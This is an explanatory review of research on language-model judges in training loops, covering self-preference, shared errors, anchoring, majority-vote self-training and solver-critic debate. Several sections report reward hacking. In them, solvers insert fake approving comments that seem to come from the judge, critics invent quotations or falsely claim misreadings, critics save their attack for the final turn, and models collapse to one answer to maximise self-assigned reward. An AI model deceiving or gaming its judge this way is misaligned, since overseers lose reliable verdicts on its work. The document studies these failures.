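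A better test would pair several policies with judges from the same family, including some clearly worse at the task than the policy. This would take little compute at Wang's scale, where adding a judge for the 0.5B policy took 2.5 to 4.4 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

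## What is lost when the judge and the optimised system share a model?

In DEEVO, one model plays every role. Many training loops likewise have a model score its own answers, because this requires no labels and no second model. Sharing a model can make the verdicts worse in three ways. The judge overrates text that resembles its own writing (self-preference), misses mistakes that it would have made too (shared errors), and is drawn towards a proposed answer if it reads that answer before working out its own (anchoring). A judge from another developer might avoid self-preference and shared errors, but anchoring could affect any judge that reads the answer first.

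### Self-preference

Early evidence came from news summaries. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model choose between their own summary of an article and one by another model or a person. They showed each pair of summaries in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time. For each pair of models, the rates at which the two preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If two models each prefer their own summaries 60% of the time, they can't both be right, so a total above 100% shows bias even without human ratings of quality.

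GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. On one of the two sets of articles, swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Recognition therefore seems to contribute to self-preference, though the researchers accept that the correlation does not prove it.

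A judge can also favour a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The same three models then compared the students' answers to two sets of open-ended questions. The leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge raises its own student's win rate above the average of the two judges' figures. A score of 23.6% would arise if two equally good students each won about 62% of comparisons judged by their own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other's.

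The table gives the scores for Mistral-7B students whose training data came from GPT-4o and Gemini, or from models descended from them.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, however, scored about zero against each other. This does not show that either is unbiased, because the score in a head-to-head comparison depends only on how much the two judges disagree. Two judges with the same bias would also score zero.

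The judges recognised their students' answers with only 30% to 53% accuracy, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge can therefore favour familiar writing habits without identifying the author. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

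Self-preference may do less harm inside an optimisation loop than on a leaderboard. If both candidates come from the judge's own model, a fixed bonus for familiar text raises both scores and leaves their order unchanged. For the shop, the bonus would matter if the program compared the model's replies with replies from staff, or if the shop used the verdicts to choose between two suppliers' assistants. It would also matter if one candidate read more like the judge's usual writing, because the loop would reward that style. Li and colleagues report a leakage score of only 5.2% in a similar case, where the judges supplied preferences between pairs of answers for DPO instead of writing answers for the student to copy. That test was a single round on fixed pairs, and a longer loop might increase the leakage.

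Some self-preference is legitimate, because a strong model often does write the better answer. It is harmful when a judge prefers its own answer even though that answer is objectively worse. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates the two and reports that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate, and that models better at a task were also better judges of it. But harmful self-preference was most common on questions that the judge itself had answered badly, and stronger models showed more of it when they did err. Judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

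### Shared errors

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the author will accept wrong answers even if it has no taste for the author's style. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap with a statistic called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. They would agree on 0.6² + 0.4²/3 = 41% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.40. The full version of κ uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it also counts near-misses.

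Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without a reference answer. They measured how similar each model was to each judge from their choices on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The average correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity to it was 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble good judges and also deserve high marks, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 with accuracy held constant. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

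The study cannot fully separate shared errors from a shared style, since models that choose the same wrong options may also write alike. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it also shows only correlations, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without changing its ability.

A judge from another developer may still make errors that correlate with those of the optimised system. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In its most extreme example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed.

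### Training on one's own verdicts

Despite these weaknesses, some self-judging loops have produced better models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write answers and score them, then trained it on the resulting preferences with DPO. After three rounds, the model was better at judging answers and outranked Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an earlier version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard of open-ended instructions. A version of GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, so Llama's bias towards its own text cannot directly explain the ranking, although the two models may favour similar kinds of answer.

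*RLSR* (2025) reports that models learned complex reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning on their own scores, and argues that this works because checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is plausible for some problems, such as integrals, which can be hard to find but easy to check by differentiating the answer. But *RLSR* also lists preventing reward hacking as an unsolved challenge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that the judge in a self-rewarding loop can stop improving while the policy continues to train. A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore also has the model grade its own verdicts and trains it on those grades. That might correct careless judging, but the model still has the same gaps in knowledge when it grades its verdicts.

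Zhou checked self-judging against held-out ground truth. In each of the main experiment's two rounds, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions, judged them, and was then trained on its own verdicts with DPO. The model's usual reasoning was turned off, and the instructions allowed only a short structured reply. This kept its accuracy artificially low, which left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

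On all 1,319 test problems, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy reached about 74 percentage points, averaged over three runs. Training for five rounds instead of two left acceptance near 90% and produced no statistically significant change in accuracy. Models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ended with gaps of 53 to 64 points on a smaller test set, so a larger model judging itself was not much safer.

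Two checks support the conclusion that the answers had become better at fooling the judge. Zhou scored them with a frozen copy of the original judge, whose false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter one. A gold-reward control left the judge–truth gap almost unchanged and raised accuracy by about 3 points, so DPO alone did not cause the effect. The control's small gain also suggests that this training could not have taught the model much under any reward.

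### Judges from other families

Zhou tested whether other models would catch the errors by having them mark the 4-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after training. The figures come from the most favourable of three runs.

| Judge | False-positive rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
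| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimous | 44% → 55% | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Llama's false-positive rate rose the least, by 9 points, compared with 25 for the policy's own model. But all the judges ended up with little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhou also trained the Qwen policy directly against the Llama judge, and the gap reached 40 points, compared with 61 on the same questions when Qwen judged itself. Using a judge from a different model family therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. Part of the reduction may have come from Llama marking more strictly from the start.

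After training, a panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over the three runs. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or 47%, in this run. Most of the failure therefore comes from how lenient each judge had become on its own, and the rest comes from the overlap between their errors.

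Overlap mattered more on programming problems, where no training had taken place. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma unanimously accepted 16% of Qwen3-1.7B's wrong programs, about 2.4 times as many as independent errors would predict. Requiring all three to agree still let through fewer wrong programs than any single judge, the best of which accepted 26%.

Using the panel as the training reward weakened it further, raising the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned to produce answers that judges in general accept. Zhou proves that no voting rule can avoid this if all the judges respond to the same signal of plausibility and extra votes in favour never count against an answer, because the rule must then accept any answer that convinces every judge.

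Majority votes have a similar limit when models answer questions instead of marking answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Zhou repeated the self-judging loop with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in random seed. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to 81–86%, while accuracy stayed near 24% and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to 75–82%. In the other two, acceptance ended at 60% and 64%, and false positives did not rise. A developer who ran the loop once could therefore have concluded that it was safe.

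Gemma's wrong answers may have fooled the judges for different reasons from Qwen's. The wrong answers accepted from Qwen became shorter on average, whereas Gemma's answers grew so long in the three inflated runs that 40% to 44% of them were cut off at the length limit, up from 14%. A Qwen judge also became more lenient towards the answers from the two inflated runs that it marked, so the change in Gemma's answers did not work only on a Gemma judge.

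### Making the judge answer first

Zhou attributes these failures to anchoring. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems by itself, yet accepted most of the wrong answers it was shown. When the judge was told to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, its false-positive rate was still 71.9% on a set of 128 problems. With commit-first judging, the judge also saw the candidate but had to write "My answer:" and its own answer before comparing the two, and could accept only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. With the same procedure, a Llama judge had a false-positive rate of 3.5%, and its discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91.

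The protection has a simple upper limit. Suppose the candidate is wrong and the judge accepts it only if its own answer is identical. The judge must then have made an error too, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the problems where the candidate is wrong.

For a judge that solves 93% of the problems, the limit is about 7%. A judge told to recompute the answer independently should also stay below 7%, so Zhou treats the 71.9% as proof that the candidate influenced the judge's solution. The excess over the limit, *Δ*, is about 0.65, so the judge's own answer must carry at least 2*Δ*² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits, of information about the candidate. This assumes that the judge solved the problem and compared the answers as instructed, but it may have given a score without solving the problem.

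Anchoring may not fully explain the ordinary judge's false positives, because that judge also had little room to calculate before scoring. Its reply format put the score before the explanation and allowed at most 256 tokens (word fragments). In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved the problem without seeing the candidate had reasoning turned on and 2,048 tokens. Its false-positive rate on the same answers was 60 to 120 times lower, but some of that difference may come from the extra working rather than from independence. A useful control would give the ordinary judge the same space to reason after reading the candidate. The finding that long reasoning reduces harmful self-preference suggests that the extra space would help.

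A more serious limitation is that the judge made few of the policy's errors, even though they shared a model. The policy had to answer without reasoning and got 20% of the problems right, while the judge could reason and got 93%. In an ordinary loop, both would reason equally well, and the judge would tend to fail on the same problems as the policy.

Suppose a policy answers 60 of 100 problems correctly, and a commit-first judge reaches the same answer on 57 of those. Suppose also that on the other 40, one such judge rarely makes the policy's mistake, while another, a copy of the policy, repeats its wrong answer 80% of the time.

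| | Judge with different errors | Copy with the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 57 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 59% | 89% |
| Judge–truth gap | −1 point | 29 points |
| Discrimination | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The copy solves at most 65 of the 100 problems (57 plus the 8 on which it doesn't repeat the error). Putting that overall accuracy into the formula gives a false-positive rate of no more than 35%, but the actual rate is 80%. The formula still holds, but it requires the judge's accuracy on the 40 problems that the policy got wrong, which is at most 20%. The limit on those problems is therefore at least 80%, too high to protect against false positives.

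How often a copy of a model would repeat its errors depends on the task. The 87% agreement on Colombian law was measured on multiple-choice questions, where every model may choose the same wrong option. On hard maths problems with free numerical answers, models' wrong answers vary much more. Zhou says that strongly correlated errors would loosen the limit, but did not test a policy and judge with equal reasoning on GSM8K.

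The programming experiment comes closer to that test because the policy reasoned normally. Zhou used best-of-16 selection on programs by Qwen3-1.7B. When the same model judged them, the judge–truth gap was 59 points, and it rose to 64 when the judge committed to a solution first. With the stronger Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

### If the judge can already solve the task

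Zhou also used independent solving as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the policy earned a reward if the two answers matched. The false positive rate stayed at zero for the Qwen policy, across about 380 wrong answers, and near 0.5% for the Gemma policy, but accuracy did not improve for either. Gemma began at 24% and ended its three runs at 21%, 26% and 23%.

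A judge that can solve 93% of the problems can supply the answers. Its solution doesn't depend on the candidate, so a developer could have it solve each problem once, store the answer and use a program to compare every candidate with that answer. This would take less compute than judging each candidate separately. The reward would then be useful only for training a fast model, or one that answers without reasoning, to match a slower one. That could be valuable, but the policy would learn nothing beyond what the judge can already do.

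Commit-first judging also loses the main advantage of a judge, which is that it may be able to check solutions to problems it cannot solve. For example, Gemini 3 Flash judged most puzzle solutions correctly after a debate, although it could solve few of the puzzles itself. If it had accepted only answers that matched its own, it would have rejected most of the correct solutions.

### Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

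A developer with no stronger solver can ask the policy to solve each question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with the test questions themselves. The model samples 64 answers to a question, a program finds the most common one, and answers that match it earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the samples, and later votes come from the updated model. No judge reads the answers, so neither their style nor a candidate answer shown to the judge can influence the reward. The reward can still be wrong when the policy and the source of the reference answers share an error, and here they share all their errors because they are the same model.

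The table gives average accuracy before and after training on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH-500 (500 maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

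The maths gains are large for a method with no labels. On MATH-500, training did nearly as well as the same reinforcement learning on the correct answers. The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat a majority vote of the original model's answers on every benchmark tested, so training did more than teach it to give the original majority answer every time.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen maths model scored lower on the easiest level of MATH-500 (25.9%) than on the middle level (36.3%), so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Training cut its answers to the easiest questions from an average of 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, to 624, so it may have learned largely to finish and state its answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that some reported gains from related methods, which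 reward a model's confidence, may come from test questions already in its training data.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the success on hard problems to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose 11 of 64 samples give the same wrong answer, 3 give the right one and 50 give various other wrong answers. The majority answer is then wrong, but the 50 other wrong answers still correctly receive a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are correct.

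This high figure overstates how useful the rewards are for training. In the example, all 11 positive rewards go to the wrong answer, and the 3 correct samples get none. Training on that question makes the model more confident in its mistake. Scattered errors do little harm, but they don't reinforce the right answer either. The gains must come mainly from questions where the majority is right, and from any skills and habits that carry over from them to other questions.

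*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement among a model's answers drives the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this bias from sampling error, where the vote misses the model's most likely answer. Drawing more samples reduces sampling error, but when the most likely answer is wrong, it makes that answer win the vote more reliably. Encouraging varied answers doesn't reverse a wrong majority either. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a bonus for variety that treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability, so the right answer may still appear among the samples but cannot become more likely than the wrong one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*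 (2026) instead checks answers with an external tool, which can overturn a wrong majority.

### Early gains and later collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such training continues on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority answer among 32 of its own samples per question and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of three training sets, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose as fast as it did with correct answers for the first 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. On all three sets, peak accuracy was about twice the original model's.

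When accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This maximises the reward, because if a model always answers "0", its answers always match. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a milder version, in which a model put a consistent wrong answer in the final-answer box while its reasoning stayed mostly intact. Its scores on other tasks, such as programming, were much the same before and after the collapse.

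Zuo and colleagues suggest that majority voting mitigates reward hacking, which seems at odds with these results. The size of the training set may explain the difference. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on only the 30 AIME problems. The model soon settled on one answer to each question, so all its samples earned the same reward and it had nothing left to learn from. With thousands of fresh questions, training keeps rewarding agreement, and giving the same answer to every question becomes easier to learn than the mathematics. However, a small set does not guarantee stability, as *Co-RL* (2026) reports that prolonged test-time training also collapsed.

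Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. In one, they took majority answers from the original model once and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached accuracy similar to training with updated labels, so updating had brought little benefit. With fixed labels, the model can no longer raise its reward by changing what counts as correct, although it still learns any errors in the original votes. In another, they trained only on the third of the questions with the strongest majorities, which can be selected without ground-truth labels. This significantly delayed the collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training on the full set with ground-truth labels.

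The third remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, and labels for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174 questions, were enough to identify that step.

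## Does training with a critic stop the system from exploiting its judge?

A developer needs some labelled questions to stop a run at its peak. Without them, the loop must do no harm if it runs too long. One proposal is to train a critic alongside the system and reward the critic whenever the judge rejects an answer, which should teach it to expose the system's tricks. But this also optimises the critic against the judge, so the critic may learn to trick the judge too.

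Debate training first improved a judge's verdicts on a reading task. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate a copy of itself about a story that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original model agreed with an unopposed consultant 72% of the time. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points without using correct answers as a reward. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve its accuracy. However, the debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

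Kenton and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, tested this on mathematics.

### The game between solver and critic

They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and half were used for training and half for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Each round had four steps.

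1. The policy, acting as solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. The same policy, acting as critic under a different prompt, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If a share *r* of the votes favours the solver, the solver earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*.

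If six of the eight votes favour the solver, for example, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Averaging the votes makes the reward depend less on luck. If the judge has a 70% chance of accepting a solution, the reward from a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.46, compared with 0.16 for the average of eight.

The critic also had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. The solver's solution had no word limit. About half of each training batch trained the policy to solve and the other half trained it to criticise, using the same weights for both.

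Kenton and colleagues compared training with a critic to training against the same judge without one, and to a control trained with a gold reward. In the first two setups, they used the reference answers only for measurement.

### A gain of two points

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
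| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points. Kenton and colleagues also express this as the share of the gap between the judge's reward and a perfect reward that debate recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

That percentage is much less certain than it looks, because it is one small difference divided by another. It would be about 66% if the control's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and about 34% if the peak were equally far above the estimate. The published intervals also imply a range of roughly 0.7 to 3.5 points for the gain itself.

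Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent when the problem's difficulty affects them all. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison overconfident. They also pooled four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, after checking that the runs behaved similarly. The critic probably raised the peak, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

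### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without one, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. Training with a critic kept accuracy near its peak for many more steps and the judge's Matthews correlation stable for much longer.

A steady decline in Matthews correlation suggests that the judge was making more errors on the new solutions. The correlation also depends on how many answers are correct, but this can't easily explain the decline. For the example judge with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, raising the solver's accuracy from 60% to 75% would lower the correlation only from 0.62 to 0.60.

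Without labels, a developer would see only the reward, and in the run without a critic a rising reward would look like progress. The 72.6% in the table is the accuracy at the best checkpoint, which Kenton and colleagues could find only because they had labels. A developer without them could train past that checkpoint and end up with a worse model, so debate's practical advantage could be much larger than two points.

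But this advantage depends on having no labels. If a team needed as few labels here as in the majority-vote experiments, it could stop the simpler run near its peak and lose only the two points. It would also save compute, because debate needed more steps to reach its best accuracy. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch improved the solver.

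A stable reward could also be misleading in a game between two learners, since both may keep changing while their win rates stay the same. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched solvers and critics from different points in a run with a 100-word limit. Later solvers beat a fixed critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed solver for roughly the first quarter. After that, neither improved consistently, and the players showed no clear sign of cycling between strategies. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time, so the plateau seems to reflect a game that had mostly settled.

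Testing the reward on new questions would not have revealed the problem in the run without a critic. The gap between training and validation rewards was much smaller when the reward came from a model judge than when it came from correct answers. With only a fifth of the training data, the run without a critic gained training reward faster, but its accuracy on new problems was worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

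### What the players learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments approving of its solution that seemed to come from the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The solver also used authoritative language, took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

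In one example, a secretary receives nine letters in order, each placed on top of the pile, and types the top letter whenever there is time. The task is to count the typing orders possible after lunch, knowing only that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch, counted the possible sets of letters remaining from the first seven, and answered 2⁷ = 128. The correct count is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some older letters after lunch before letter 9 arrives. The judge repeated the solver's steps, including the mistaken assumption, and accepted the answer.

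With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts but did not show the same hacking behaviour late in training. Some critiques were also useful. One problem asked for the smallest product of two sums that add to 8. The solver used a value that satisfied one necessary condition, but the critic pointed out that no three positive numbers could produce it. The relevant cubic equation has only one real root at that value, and the solution needed three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed and rejected the answer.

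However, the critic became less honest about correct solutions. Its default prompt told it to confirm them, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely did, and it sometimes objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The reward explains this change, since confirming a correct solution gives the judge another reason to accept it, whereas an objection that wins even one of eight votes earns a reward of 0.125. The critic behaved the same way under a different prompt that told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

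Letting an untrained critic agree with the solver can make the judge more accurate. If the critic is trained with a reward of 1 − *r*, its instructions still allow it to agree, but the reward penalises it for doing so. The method therefore depends on the judge being able to dismiss bad objections. In one printed example, the critic attacked a correct solution to a problem about a geometric sequence, and the judge rechecked the disputed case and ruled for the solver.

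### How the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards long text. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. When the judge rejects nearly everything, the solver has little to learn from. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restricts them.

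Word limits prevented this, but they also prevent the critic from fully explaining a subtle error. With 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. Since 150 words was the highest limit tested, the experiment doesn't show how high the limit can go before it stops working. Tasks that need longer explanations might have no limit that allows a good critique and also prevents hacking.

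The problem was worse with a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Its valid objections mostly concerned copying mistakes. Even so, the judge's Matthews correlation stayed higher with this critic than with none.

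When the solver could also rebut the critique, the weakened judge stayed more accurate, and the solver nearly matched the validation accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a rebuttal, which fits the small effect rebuttals had on fixed answers. So rebuttals may be most useful when the judge can't detect a bluff on its own. But the extra round didn't make the arguments more honest. The solver's rebuttals became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

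Kenton and colleagues also prompted the solver to give convincing wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. In a further test with the weakened judge, they prompted the critic to mislead as well. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them, yet the solver's accuracy improved by about as much as with an ordinary critic. Training overrode the harmful instruction where honesty earned more reward, which was true for the solver but not for the critic. These were mild tests, because a prompt is easier to override than dishonest behaviour that a model has already learned.

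### Alternatives that failed

In a preliminary test by Kenton and colleagues, the policy hacked the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it saw only one. This comparison had seemed a promising alternative to a critic, because a correct solution might help the judge notice the flaw in a wrong one. The preferred solution earned a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the policy could exploit this because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

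The reward is also a problem because one solution must win even when both are wrong. If a policy solves a hard problem 20% of the time, two independent attempts will both fail 64% of the time. Training then rewards whichever wrong solution the judge prefers. A judge that scores each solution separately can at least reject both.

Kenton and colleagues also tried requiring numbered steps of limited length to make solutions easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly. They speculate that the format distracted the model from the mathematics. In other preliminary runs, they allowed debates to end in a draw or used a frozen critic, and the results were similar to or worse than training with no critic. They conclude that the critic must learn alongside the solver.

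To test whether the critic could do better than in the main runs, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic using correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. It could therefore learn to recognise errors that it struggled to get the judge to accept, either because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to provide a clear reward or because the critic's arguments did not change them. A team with labels might do better to train the critic to judge solutions itself than to persuade a separate judge.

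### Does the critic have to learn?

*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, reached a different conclusion about frozen critics. It found that adding a critic often helped, but optimising the critic made no measurable difference overall. The group selected among sampled answers and critiques instead of training any weights. This lets researchers optimise the solver and critic separately, but it is only a stand-in for training.

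For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each solution was correct after reading one critique. An unoptimised critic uses the average of these probabilities as the solution's score, whereas an optimised critic gives more weight to the critiques that hurt the solution most. The solver then favours solutions with high scores. If *k* is a solution's rank among 50, with 50 the best, the chance that best-of-*n* selects it is

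(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

Every solution has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* = 1, and the top solution's chance rises to 18% when *n* = 10. Applying the same formula to critiques, in reverse order, makes the critic stronger.

The test covered 28 questions from three sources, LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (formal proofs). Without a critic, stronger selection by the judge lowered accuracy on code but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on code and proofs. A rebuttal improved accuracy on code and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. Giving the solver more reasoning tokens worked less well than debate on code and puzzles, but better on proofs.

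Optimising the critic did help on some programming questions, where a stronger critic could find an input on which the program failed. In one question, a random walker starts at the centre of a tree and paints every point it visits, and the program must calculate the average number of steps it takes to paint them all. One critique tested a centre with two neighbours, for which the program's formula gives 6 steps, and stated that the correct answer was 4. The judge then put the program's chance of being correct at 0%. Both answers were wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first neighbour and then an average of two round trips of two steps each to reach the other. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the input does expose the program's error, but the judge accepted a false calculation because it could not or did not check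 it.

The disagreement with Kenton and colleagues may be partly because the two groups optimised the solver to different degrees. For best of 10, the formula given earlier yields a KL divergence of only 1.4, and reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further. A fixed critic might catch flaws in the best of ten ordinary solutions but miss tricks that a solver develops over a long run. Arcadia Alignment says that its method can't detect hacking habits that spread between questions, and that it may not have optimised the solver enough for a stronger critic to matter.

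Another reason may be that the unoptimised critic's score was averaged over 50 critiques of each solution, which removes much of the noise from the judge's verdict. Training runs normally use far fewer critiques per solution. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that averaging the score over extra critiques helped a lot, whereas searching them for the most damaging critique helped little except on code with rebuttals. Averaging verdicts over several critiques from a fixed critic might therefore be an alternative to training the critic that uses less compute, but nobody has tested it in a long training run. The sample also had only ten programming questions, so a modest benefit from optimising the critic could easily have gone unnoticed.

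### When the critic cheats but answers improve

Accuracy rose during debate training in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, even as the critic learned to exploit the judge. The critic condemned both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to approve of the solution at first and attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

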